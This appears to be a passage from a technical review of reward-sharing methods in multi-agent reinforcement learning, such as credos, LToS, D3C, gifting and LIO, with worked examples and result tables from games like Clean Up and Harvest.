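Agents that trained in a full group from the start did not learn this, because the benefit comes many steps later. They ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Adding agents one at a time fixed this. An agent alone gets 2 points from a green mushroom, and with one companion it still gets 1, so it learns to eat green ones before they become unattractive in the short run. The agents had therefore solved the main problem before they began sharing rewards.

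### Different versions, different thresholds

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests reward sharing in nine environments, most of them adapted from Melting Pot to run much faster. It varies the weight an agent gives to another agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 for selfish agents to 1 for a team reward. The table shows the average collective return in four of the environments.

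| Relative weight on another's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| **Commons Harvest (open)** | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| **Mushrooms** | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| **Coop Mining** | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

In Clean Up, agents did best when they weighed their own reward twice as heavily as another agent's, as in Willis and colleagues' experiment. With a team reward, they earned only a little more than half as much. In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone but need partners to mine gold, a weight of 0.25 was nearly as good as any other.

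The other two results differ from the earlier ones. In the open version of Commons Harvest, agents needed a full team reward to come within 5 per cent of their best result, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents recovered while still weighing their own reward 2.5 times as heavily as others' rewards. Sharing also clearly helped in Mushrooms, likely because Guo and colleagues did not add agents one at a time, so their agents may not have learned the long-term value of the shared mushrooms by themselves. The measured threshold therefore depends on the version of the game and the training as well as on the conflict of interest.

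The learning algorithm can matter too. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents in another version of the harvest game, where agents can temporarily remove each other from play. Agents using PPO, the policy gradient method that Willis and colleagues also used, overharvested and never recovered. Agents using deep Q-networks also overharvested at first but gradually learned restraint, although this took many more training steps.

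Caftory and colleagues then got PPO agents to cooperate without a fixed sharing rule. They compared whole episodes by a measure of group success, such as the total harvest, and trained a model to predict which actions led to the better episodes. The agents learned from this model's rewards instead of from rewards for the apples they ate. In one version, the model gave a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it, and leaving such apples uneaten helps keep a patch alive. Someone must choose the measure of success, and Caftory and colleagues tested the method only in this game.

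### Agreeing to share

Willis and colleagues intend reward sharing to be a contract that independent agents could sign, such as fishing nations that agree to exchange part of their profits. The contract must be binding, or agents in Clean Up could benefit from the cleaner's work and then refuse to share their rewards. Courts or automatically executed contracts might enforce the agreement.

Agents also need a reason to sign a reward-sharing contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they have a reason because without the contract both would defect and get 1 instead of 3. In Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate can defect and get 4, so it has no reason to accept a contract that would leave it with 3. The training experiments did not address this problem, because the researchers set the share of reward each agent kept and the agents could not refuse it.

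## Sharing within teams and across a whole population

In Willis and colleagues' training experiments, each agent divided what it gave away equally among all the others. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied agents that can share more with a small team than with everyone else. Unlike the teams in Dota 2, these teams are not opponents, and all of them can do well at once. Each agent learns from a weighted sum of three rewards:

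signal = ψ × (own reward) + φ × (mean own reward of its team) + ω × (mean own reward of all agents)

The weights add up to 1, and Radke and colleagues call them the agent's credo. A credo of (1, 0, 0) is selfish, and (0, 0, 1) is full sharing, in which all agents get the same signal. The team mean and the population mean both include the agent's own reward. If six agents form three pairs and have the credo (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), each agent puts a total weight of 0.53 on its own reward, 0.33 on its teammate's and 0.03 on each outsider's.

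### When cooperating pays

Radke and colleagues first consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner a larger benefit *b*. An agent gains by cooperating if *b* times its weight on the partner's reward is more than *c* times its weight on its own. If the agent knows only that its partner is a teammate with probability ν, the condition for cooperating to be at least as good as defecting is

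φ(νb − c)/m + ω(b − c)/N ≥ ψc

where *m* is the size of a team and *N* the number of agents.

The published condition is different, and it gives wrong answers for mixed credos. It averages rewards over the two players instead of the whole team or population. Radke and colleagues also rescale the team term, but not the others, in the last steps of the derivation. This error doesn't matter if agents care only about their team, but it does if they are also partly selfish. Suppose *b* is 5, *c* is 1, half of all partners are teammates and ω is 0. Under the published condition, agents should stop cooperating once ψ is above 0.14. The limit would be 0.33 without the rescaling error, and it is 0.23 when rewards are also averaged over a five-agent team.

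In the experiments, agents could see which team their partner belonged to, so the incentives for teammates and outsiders can be worked out separately. The table shows both for 25 agents in five teams of five.

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Cooperating with a teammate pays if b/c is above | Cooperating with an outsider pays if b/c is above |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Never pays | Never pays |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | Never pays |
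| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 2.25 | Never pays |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 7.25 | 7.25 |

In the last row, each agent's concern for others is spread over 24 agents, so even a little selfishness makes defecting worthwhile unless the benefit is large.

### Twenty-five agents in five teams

Radke and colleagues trained 25 agents with deep Q-networks for a million episodes. In each episode, every agent played one round with a random partner. It could see which team the partner was on, but not the partner's identity or past actions. The benefit was always 5. The researchers tried costs of 1, 2 and 3, three probabilities of meeting a teammate (0.06, 0.2 and 0.5), and all 21 credos that can be made in steps of 0.2. All agents in a run had the same credo, and each run was repeated five times.

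Selfish agents quickly learned to defect, and agents with full sharing learned to cooperate with everyone. With a ψ of 0.2 and a cost of 1, agents cooperated more when they shared mainly with their team than with the population. This fits the table, since *b*/*c* was 5. Under the published condition, agents sharing mainly with the population should have had a strong incentive to cooperate.

Surprisingly, agents that cared only about their team cooperated with teammates and almost always with outsiders too when the cost was 1 and the chance of meeting a teammate was 0.2. Defecting on an outsider would have earned their team more. Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, reports that only one agent across all runs of this setting learned to defect on outsiders, and the others kept cooperating despite its defection.

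Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that games with teammates gave agents strong positive feedback for cooperating. Another possibility is that the agents failed to notice what they could gain by defecting. In a team of five, defecting on an outsider raises an agent's signal by only a fifth of *c*, and the signal also depends on the results of four other games.

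An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained 30 agents in five teams of six, with full sharing inside each team and a cost of 1. The agents defected on outsiders when the benefit was 2 but cooperated with them when it was 5. A larger benefit makes teammates' results vary more without changing what the team gains by defecting on an outsider. If this added variation explains the cooperation, agents better at credit assignment might cooperate less with outsiders.

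### Clean Up with three pairs

The second experiment used Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents clean the river. Six agents formed three pairs, and Radke and colleagues again tested all 21 credos, running each eight times for 160 million steps. They report the mean reward per agent in a 1,000-step episode. Multiplying this mean by six gives the collective return, because sharing under a common credo does not change the total.

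| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Mean reward | Collective return | Roles in a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 230.3 | 1,382 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 305.5 | 1,833 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 299.4 | 1,796 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 249.8 | 1,499 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners |

Selfish agents did worst. With five of the credos, agents earned at least 30 per cent more than they did with full sharing. One was (0.2, 0, 0.8), which combines wide sharing with slight selfishness. The other four put most of the weight on the team: (0, 1, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

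With six agents, the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) makes an agent weigh its own reward 2.5 times as heavily as any other agent's. Willis and colleagues' estimate for Clean Up was between 2 and 2.5, and the best setting in SocialJax was 2. This agreement is encouraging because the studies used different versions of the game. With the 25 agents of the first experiment, the same credo gave a ratio of 7.25.

### Why full sharing left too many cleaners

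Radke and colleagues suggest that cleaners under full sharing receive so much from the two pickers that they have no incentive to pick apples themselves. But incentives alone cannot explain why they don't pick. In the published runs, two pickers gathered just over 700 apples each under full sharing, while four pickers gathered about 600 each with slight selfishness. Switching to the second arrangement would have raised each fully sharing agent's reward from 233 to about 400. Either the agents could not detect this benefit, or no agent could bring it about by switching alone.

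Radke and colleagues' other explanation is that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share rewards. Under full sharing, an agent that picks an apple gets a sixth of the reward. With the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8), it gets a third, so picking an apple has twice the effect on its reward signal.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) tested this by varying the size of a single, fully sharing team. In Clean Up, teams of two and four had the highest mean reward. In the team of four, two agents cleaned, one in the top half of the river and the other in the bottom half. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch and added few apples. Fully sharing agents gain nothing from duplicated work, so these two seem not to have learned which actions help.

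However, a larger team also meant more agents in the same orchard, which could lower the mean reward even if they all learned perfectly. The same paper avoids this problem in a simpler game by comparing each team with the best result possible for its size. Agents move between four places. Visiting one makes a reward available at another, and the remaining two are useless. A single agent earned 25 per cent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67 per cent, but larger teams brought diminishing returns. Agents in the larger teams learned similar values for all four places and made more visits than necessary to the one that makes the reward available, much like an orchard team with too many cleaners.

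The game also shows why some sharing helps. An agent that makes the reward available gets nothing for doing so if it is alone. If a teammate is collecting a reward at that moment, the agent immediately gets a share and can learn that its visit was useful.

The evidence therefore favours credit assignment, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation that selfishness makes picking more attractive and the fully sharing agents happened to pick too little. Neither paper reports a test that would separate the two explanations. One such test would keep full sharing but make credit assignment easier with a method such as difference rewards. If the agents then settled on two cleaners, credit assignment would be the cause.

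The roles also come from one run per credo, chosen to show the most common behaviour. Four pickers with 600 apples each would give a mean reward of 400, well above the reported averages of about 300. Other runs must have had lower rewards, or the agents in these runs reached 600 apples each only late in training.

### What happens to outsiders

Like a selfish agent, an agent that cares only about its team puts no weight on outsiders. Sharing within a team harms outsiders when it helps the members do something at outsiders' expense that they could not or would not do alone. In Baker's Oasis, for example, two allies could keep a third agent away from the food. Teams have less opportunity to do this in Clean Up. Agents there can punish each other with a beam, but Radke and colleagues found in 2022 that they rarely did.

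Teams free-rode in Clean Up. With three pairs, two usually split into a cleaner and a picker, while both members of the third picked apples. The next table uses the average collective returns to estimate each agent's reward after sharing. It assumes that the four pickers gather equal amounts and the cleaners gather none.

| | (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleaner** | 230 | 244 | 180 |
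| **Picker whose teammate cleans** | 230 | 336 | 269 |
| **Picker whose teammate also picks** | 230 | 336 | 449 |

With wide sharing and slight selfishness, even the cleaners earn more than under full sharing. With team sharing, the cleaners earn about a fifth less, and the free-riding pair earns twice as much as the average member of the other two pairs. Everyone is still probably better off than in a group of selfish agents, because selfish agents hardly clean.

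Radke and colleagues report high equality for both credos, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means that all agents receive the same reward. The estimates in the table correspond to about 0.93 for (0.2, 0, 0.8) and 0.80 for (0.2, 0.8, 0). These figures describe rewards after sharing. If rewards are shared only in the training signal and no agent hands over any apples, the cleaners end up with nothing under all three credos.

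*Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas* (2022) gives agents in Clean Up an action for choosing a team, so they can switch teams or belong to none. An agent in a team can clean full time and still earn reward, but one without a team must pick apples to earn any.

### Agents that set their own credo

A designer rarely knows the best credo in advance. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) therefore gave each agent a second learner that adjusts its credo. Every 96 episodes, this learner can move 0.2 of the weight from one part of the credo to another. It is trained with Q-learning to increase the agent's average reward after sharing.

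Agents can now have different credos, so the sharing rule had to change. Each agent contributes the fraction φ of its own reward to a team pool and the fraction ω to a pool for the whole population. The members then share each pool in proportion to their weights for it. If a picker earns 10, a cleaner earns nothing, and both put all their weight on the same pool, each gets 5. If the picker puts only half its weight on that pool, the pool contains 5, and the picker gets a third of it and the cleaner two thirds. The picker then has 6.67 in total and the cleaner 3.33.

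So the picker gains by sharing less, at least until the cleaner stops cleaning. The cleaner loses nothing by putting all its weight on the pool. In one of the two pairs that kept separate roles throughout the published run, the cleaner put more weight on the population, and the picker kept slightly more for itself.

All agents began with full sharing. After 320 million steps, the self-tuning agents had a mean reward of 320, 21 per cent more than the 264 for agents that kept full sharing. Agents with a fixed credo of (0, 1, 0) did somewhat better than the self-tuning agents. In the published run, three agents cleaned at first, and one of them switched to picking apples in the second half of training. Radke and Tilbury ran each setting only four times. They also used a newer version of the training software, and fully sharing agents trained with it settled on three cleaners instead of four,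 so the exact division of labour under full sharing depends on details of the training.

Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, report a gain of 34.2 per cent over full sharing with the same method. They then trained new agents with credos fixed from the start at the values the earlier agents had learned. These values differed from agent to agent. The new agents earned slightly more than agents with the credo (0, 1, 0), the previous best, and shared the rewards much more equally. This may be because different credos push agents towards different roles from the beginning. With six agents and 21 possible credos for each, there are about 86 million combinations, so a designer could not have found these values by testing every combination.

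## Neighbours that learn how much to share

Radke and Tilbury's agents adjusted how much they shared with their team and with everyone. But an agent might do better to share with one particular neighbour, and only while it needs that neighbour's help. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, LToS, that allows this. It is for agents linked in a network, such as traffic lights at connected junctions, whose actions mainly affect their neighbours. Each agent chooses how to divide its reward and can change the division as the situation changes, whereas Willis and colleagues looked for one share that every agent keeps throughout a game.

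### How a reward moves

Each agent has two policies. The high-level policy divides the agent's next reward into fractions, one for itself and one for each neighbour. The agents tell each other these fractions, and each agent's low-level policy then chooses an action, taking into account the fractions its neighbours have promised it. After the environment has paid the agents, they divide their rewards as announced:

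signal of agent i = sum of (fraction agent j gives to i) × (own reward of j), over i itself and its neighbours

An agent's fractions always add up to 1, so the total stays the same.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, form a line in that order, so A and C are both neighbours of B but not of each other. They earn rewards of 10, 4 and 6. A gives B 30 per cent of its reward, B gives 20 per cent to each neighbour, and C gives B half.

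| | Goes to A | Goes to B | Goes to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's reward of 10** | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| **B's reward of 4** | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| **C's reward of 6** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Signal** | 7.8 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

The total is 20 before and after sharing. B passes on only its own reward, so nothing that A earns reaches C.

Suppose that B can give up 2 points to help A and C earn 2 more each. This changes B's signal by −1.2 + 0.6 + 1 = 0.4, so B helps. A can give up 1 point to help B earn 3 more, but this would change A's signal by −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so A refuses, although the group would gain 2. If B gave A 30 per cent of its reward instead of 20, the change would be +0.2 and A would help. An agent can therefore get a neighbour to help by sharing more of its own reward with that neighbour.

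### Training the two policies

The low-level policy uses a form of Q-learning to maximise the agent's own signal, while the high-level policy learns to maximise the total for all agents. Each agent estimates how much its future signal would change if a neighbour gave it a slightly larger fraction, and sends the estimate to that neighbour. The neighbour then shifts its fractions towards the agents that sent the highest estimates.

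This shift adds as much to one agent's signal as it takes from another's, so the high-level policy can increase the total only by changing what agents do.

The best fractions and the best actions depend on each other, so Yi and colleagues alternate between training the high-level policy, which chooses the fractions, and the low-level policies, which choose the actions. They generally update the high-level policy less often, which gives the low-level policies time to adapt. To save computation, they ignore how a change in the fractions would affect what the low-level policies learn next. Each agent also chooses its fractions separately, which only approximates the best joint choice.

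### What the agents learned to share

Yi and colleagues compared LToS with the same agents without sharing and with agents that shared fixed fractions. They ran each method five times.

The first task was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents start on either side of the middle of a corridor, which has a goal worth 1 point in the middle and another at each end. If both go for the nearby middle goal, only one gets the point, but if they go to opposite ends, each gets almost 1. Selfish agents went for the middle and averaged about 0.5. Agents that always gave away half their reward learned to cooperate, but slowly. LToS agents learned faster, and about as well as a single program that controlled both agents. In their solution, one agent at first gave its whole reward to the other. The giver then gained nothing by taking the middle goal, and the receiver did best if both agents reached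 a goal.

In the second task, Jungle, an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating food and 2 for attacking another agent, which loses 4. Each agent shares reward with its three nearest neighbours. The table shows the average reward per step as the map becomes more crowded.

| Number of agents | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| **Fixed sharing** | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
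| **Learned sharing** | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| **Estimated upper limit** | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

With fixed sharing, each agent kept half its reward and gave a sixth to each of its three neighbours. An attacker therefore kept 1 of its 2 points. If it was the victim's neighbour, it also took on 0.67 points of the victim's loss, so attacking was still worth 0.33 points, less than the 0.5 from eating but more than doing nothing. Agents would have had to keep at most 40 per cent of their reward to remove the incentive completely.

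Fixed sharing did worse than no sharing with 40 or 50 agents. Yi and colleagues apparently searched for the best fixed share with 20 agents and used it for the other group sizes, so another share might have worked better in larger groups. The advantage of learned sharing over no sharing also shrank, from 0.19 with 10 agents to 0.05 with 50.

The number of neighbours had an irregular effect. With 20 agents, LToS scored between 0.83 and 0.86 when each agent had one to three neighbours, 0.66 with four and 0.80 with five. Yi and colleagues suggest that dividing a reward among more neighbours is harder to learn, but this does not explain why the score rose again with five.

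In the third task, each agent controlled the traffic lights at one junction, and its own reward was minus the length of the queues there. The next table shows the average number of red lights a vehicle waited for at each junction.

| Road network | No sharing | Fixed sharing | Learned sharing | Estimated lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid with 36 junctions** | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
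| **Part of Shenzhen, 33 junctions** | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

In the grid, most agents kept less of their reward during the two busy periods, and least during the busier one. Agents at inner junctions kept similar shares in light traffic but more varied shares in heavy traffic. Yi and colleagues call the retained share "selfishness" and conclude that the agents became less selfish when they needed to cooperate more closely. The name is misleading here because the rewards are negative. An agent that keeps less of its reward passes more of its penalty to its neighbours, which gives them a reason to help shorten its queues.

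Under learned sharing, unlike fixed sharing, the fractions changed over time and could differ between neighbours. The experiments do not show which of these differences mattered more.

Some tasks can be solved without learning how much to share. *Dynamic Multi-Agent Reward Sharing* (Tisch, 2024) tested a simplified version of LToS in a game where one trapped agent loses 1 point per step until two others have each stepped on a button, at a penalty of 0.1 points. Selfish agents never freed the trapped agent, but agents with learned sharing did, and so did agents that received the average reward.

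### Sharing losses to avoid bad equilibria

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sharing rule but lets every agent share with every other. It works with losses, such as travel time, instead of rewards. The fractions form a matrix in which each agent controls one row, and every row adds up to 1.

Their objective is to lower the price of anarchy, which measures how bad the worst equilibrium can be. This is usually too hard to compute, so they prove an upper bound on a local version of it, which considers only the next small learning step. Each agent calculates

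1 + (step size) × max(0, relative rate at which its loss after sharing is rising + a correction)

and the local price of anarchy is at most about the largest of these values. Reducing the bound leads to a rule they call "improve-stay, suffer-shift". An agent keeps its fractions while its loss after sharing is falling and changes them when it rises. If it cannot calculate which change would help, it tries slightly different fractions for a few training steps and moves the opposite way if its results get worse. All agents start out almost completely selfish, keeping 99 per cent of their losses.

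In one test, four drivers chose between two routes, which took 65 minutes each if the drivers split evenly. After a link was added between the routes, each driver had a reason to take the same shortcut, but the journey took 80 minutes when all four did. These times would result, for example, if two stretches of road took 10 minutes for each car using them, two others always took 45 minutes and the link took no time. A driver who left the shortcut would lose 5 minutes but save the other three 10 minutes each. Selfish learners all stayed on the shortcut, while drivers using D3C came close to the best possible average journey time.

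In a five-agent version of Clean Up, D3C raised total and individual rewards compared with selfish learning. Agents with a team reward always settled on two cleaners and three pickers, but D3C agents took turns, and each earned some reward itself. D3C can also produce teams, as it did in a simulated election between two parties with two candidates each. Every candidate ended up splitting about 92 per cent of its losses equally with its party colleague.

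D3C agents also came close to the best possible return in Coins, though they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins. The settings listed for this game add a constant of 100 to the measured change in results, far more than any likely change, so the agents would have moved away from the fractions they tried even when their results improved. Their fractions must therefore have changed largely at random, and it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

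Because the rule accounts only for the effect of one small step, it can also miss better outcomes that require a larger change. Gemp and colleagues describe a two-player game in which even agents that fully share their losses reach the worse of two stable outcomes three times in seven.

### Altruism and fairness in one formula

LToS and D3C don't distinguish between equal and unequal rewards if the total is the same. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which came out in July 2026 in the format of a 2022 conference, adds a preference for equality. For two agents with positive returns, the signal is

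signal = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ, which is at most 1, controls fairness. When ρ is 1, the signal is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values penalise inequality more strongly. The paper says that agents ignore inequality when ρ is 0, but in the formula this happens when ρ is 1.

For Clean Up, the researchers set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. If two agents earn 6 each, both signals are 6. If they earn 10 and 2, the signals are about 3.4 and 6.5, so sharing no longer preserves the total, which falls from 12 to 9.9. If they earn 10 and 0, the signal for the agent that earned 10 is only 0.02.

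The formula would work badly with the reward from a single step, since two agents rarely pick apples at the same moment. The researchers instead apply it to each agent's return, the discounted sum of its rewards from that step onwards. An agent then gets credit for actions that lead to a more equal distribution later.

They trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed, with ten runs per method:

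| Method | Combined reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruism and fairness** | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| **Team reward** | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| **Inequity aversion (a penalty for unequal rewards)** | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| **Selfish** | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

A team reward gives agents the right incentive to maximise the total, so the new signal's advantage over it must come from how the agents learned. Pairs with a team reward always settled on one cleaner and one picker. They cleaned almost as much as the pairs with the new signal, but earned about 38 per cent less per cleaning action.

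In Harvest, where agents must avoid depleting the apples, agents using the new method earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with a team reward and 0.49 for selfish agents. This comparison used only one random seed. Altruism mattered more than fairness in Harvest, because even selfish agents earned similar amounts to each other.

The researchers chose α and ρ by trying different values, and they suggest that agents could learn them instead. They also found that the agents tended not to punish free riders.

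*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes a more direct way for neighbours to compare their rewards. An agent that did at least as well as expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the sender's reward, and this difference changes both agents' reward signals. Using an average makes the method respond to lasting exploitation instead of a single lucky step.

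### Why would a selfish agent accept?

A city that owns all its traffic lights can install LToS in each of them, but independent owners would have to agree to it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), in which agents reward each other for particular actions, points out that self-interested parties may not adopt a global reward. The same objection applies to sharing fractions chosen to raise the total reward.

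In the line network, C gives half its reward to B, and B helps in return. C then earns 8 instead of 6, but has 4.4 after sharing. If C kept everything, B would stop helping and C would have 6.8. Even the smallest share that would get B to help takes more from C than the help adds. A selfish C would therefore keep its whole reward, and the group would lose 2 points.

Agents have more reason to refuse a share of another agent's reward when that reward is negative. An agent benefits from passing its losses to its neighbours, and neither LToS nor D3C lets the neighbours refuse them.

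Gemp and colleagues cite an economics theorem that no scheme can always achieve the highest total, avoid adding or losing money, make everyone want to join and result in an equilibrium at the same time. D3C guarantees only that sharing leaves the total unchanged. To make joining more attractive, D3C starts agents out selfish and can penalise them for moving away from selfishness, although the experiments set this penalty to zero or almost zero. The main argument for joining is that agents did better individually in several of the games, but in those games all agents were in similar positions.

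Gemp and colleagues also consider groups in which only some agents use D3C. In their ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's loss is 9 if all are selfish. If five use D3C and reach their best joint outcome, their losses fall to 8.2 each, while the selfish players' losses rise above 9. Each player decides separately how to treat every other player, so the five can cooperate with each other and not with the selfish players. In Clean Up, by contrast, a selfish agent can pick the apples that grow because others cleaned the river.

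Gemp and colleagues suggest that D3C could develop into a market in which agents trade losses for information that helps others learn. They write that it would first need a negotiation phase in which agents can accept or decline each exchange.

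## Gifts, incentive payments and traded stakes

LToS and D3C build reward sharing into how agents learn, so the owner of a selfish agent has to accept this in advance. Other researchers leave the agents selfish but let them reward each other, and the agents learn during training whether doing so is worthwhile.

### Gifts as an extra action

The simplest method is to add "give a gift" to the actions an agent can take. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with ten agents in the apple-picking game Harvest. Each agent learned with a deep Q-network and had two beams. One removed other agents from play for 25 steps. The other delivered a gift worth 1, divided equally among the agents it reached. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who pays:

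- The giver loses 1 for each gift.
- Each agent has 40 points per episode that it can only give away.
- Each agent gets one point to give away for every two apples it picks.

Only the first rule helped. It takes each gift out of the giver's own reward, while the other two add new reward. Under those two rules, as without gifts, the agents overharvested between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recovered by removing each other from play more often. Under the first rule, the harvest dipped only slightly and peaked around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the other cases.

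Gifting almost died out under all three rules. The agents all looked alike, so none could return a favour or stop giving to an agent that never gave back.

Lupu and Precup attribute the faster recovery mainly to early practice at aiming rather than to generosity. Early in training, agents often fire the gift beam at random and lose 1 unit of reward if anyone is in range. They learn to remove nearby agents to avoid this loss, so they already aim well by the time the apples run short. If so, a beam that penalized its user and gave the target nothing might have worked as well, but Lupu and Precup did not test one. They also suspect that gifts encouraged restraint. When they switched off both beams, agents that had trained with gifts that reduced the giver's reward became greedy more slowly, though they still became greedy in the end.

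In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved that agents never give costly gifts at equilibrium in a game played once. An agent that withholds a gift of 10 keeps 10 more, whatever the others do. Gifting therefore creates no new equilibria, but it can affect which existing equilibrium the agents learn. The table shows how often agents with deep Q-networks learned to hunt together in the Stag Hunt, over 1,024 runs per setting. Joint hunting earned 2 and foraging 1, and each gift was worth 10.

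| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunting alone loses 2** | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| **Hunting alone loses 6** | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| **Hunting alone loses 10** | 0% | 19.0% |
| **Loses 6, four agents** | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| **Loses 6, ten rounds per episode** | 0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky, but most groups still failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that gifts were slightly harmful in the low-risk game because the extra actions made exploration harder.

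The paper attributes the benefit to a reduction in the recipient's risk. That cannot be the reason in its mathematical analysis, where gifts also made joint hunting more likely. Both agents choose at the same moment, so a gift adds the same expected amount to the recipient's reward whether the recipient hunts or forages, and this amount cancels out of the policy gradient. The result would be the same if the giver lost the 10 points and the recipient got nothing.

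The benefit in that analysis must come from the giver's loss. Actions that include a gift earn so little that hunting and foraging without a gift both earn more than average. Policy gradient then strengthens both, but it gives a larger boost to the one the agent already uses more often. An agent that initially favors hunting can therefore settle on it before the risk drives it to forage. Deep Q-networks learn from noisy samples, so the gifts themselves may have mattered more in the experiments.

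### Learning what a payment will do

An agent that learns by ordinary reinforcement has trouble discovering that a gift can change another agent's behaviour. It looks for actions that raise its reward within an episode, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from the gift, often many episodes later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* addresses this with a method called LIO, which gives each agent a payment rule separate from its policy. The rule is a neural network that decides how much to pay each of the others, based on what the agent observes and what they do. Training repeats four steps:

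1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more in total, including payments.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent works out how different payments in the first episode would have changed the others' updates, and how those changes would have affected its own reward in the second. It then adjusts its payment rule.

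The paper works through these updates in a Prisoner's Dilemma where an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the other agent 2 by cooperating. Suppose that agent 1 pays agent 2 and that agent 2 has a learning step of 0.1. Agent 2 then updates its probability of cooperating as follows:

new probability = old probability + 0.1 × (payment for cooperating − payment for defecting − 1)

If agent 1 gives agent 2 one more point for cooperating, agent 2's next probability of cooperating rises by 0.1. Agent 1 earns 2 more whenever agent 2 cooperates, so its own next expected reward rises by 0.2. One more point for defecting lowers that expected reward by 0.2. If agent 1's learning step is 1, it raises the payment for cooperating by 0.2 and cuts the payment for defecting by 0.2.

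| Update | Payment for cooperating | Payment for defecting | Agent 2's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Falls from 0.50 to 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Falls from 0.44 to 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | Rises from 0.42 to 0.44 |

Cooperation begins to rise once the two payments differ by more than 1, the amount agent 2 gives up by cooperating. The paper proves that two agents reach mutual cooperation if both learn this way.

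However, the proof treats payments as free. In the first row, agent 2 cooperates half the time, so raising the payment for cooperating by one point would cost agent 1 about 0.5 immediately and return only 0.2 after the next update. If agent 1 bore the full cost and looked only one update ahead, it would cut the payment. This would be a mistake in the long run, because a payment just above 1 secures cooperation worth 2. The researchers had the same problem in that a large cost drove payments to zero before the agents could learn what the payments did. In Clean Up, they counted only a ten-thousandth of each payment as a cost, so nearly all of it was added reward.

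In Escape Room, groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible collective returns of 9 and 8, respectively. Agents that treated giving a reward as just another action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Their combined return was nearly as high as that of agents under central control.

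The picker's payments were not always accurate. At first it paid more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, but later it paid for misses too. The researchers suggest it had forgotten the difference because its partner no longer missed.

A LIO agent can also take advantage of others. When one played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and defected itself. The pair's total was about −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. The rewards the LIO agent gave were not deducted from its own, so it kept the full benefit of its partner's cooperation.

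### Trading stakes in future rewards

A LIO agent must work out how much each of another agent's actions is worth to it. An agent with a stake in the other's rewards has a simpler task, because it gains whenever the other does. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), agents acquire such stakes by trading. Each agent starts with all of its own reward. At every step, it can offer to exchange a share of its reward for an equal share of the other's, or to reverse an earlier exchange. A trade happens only if both agents want it.

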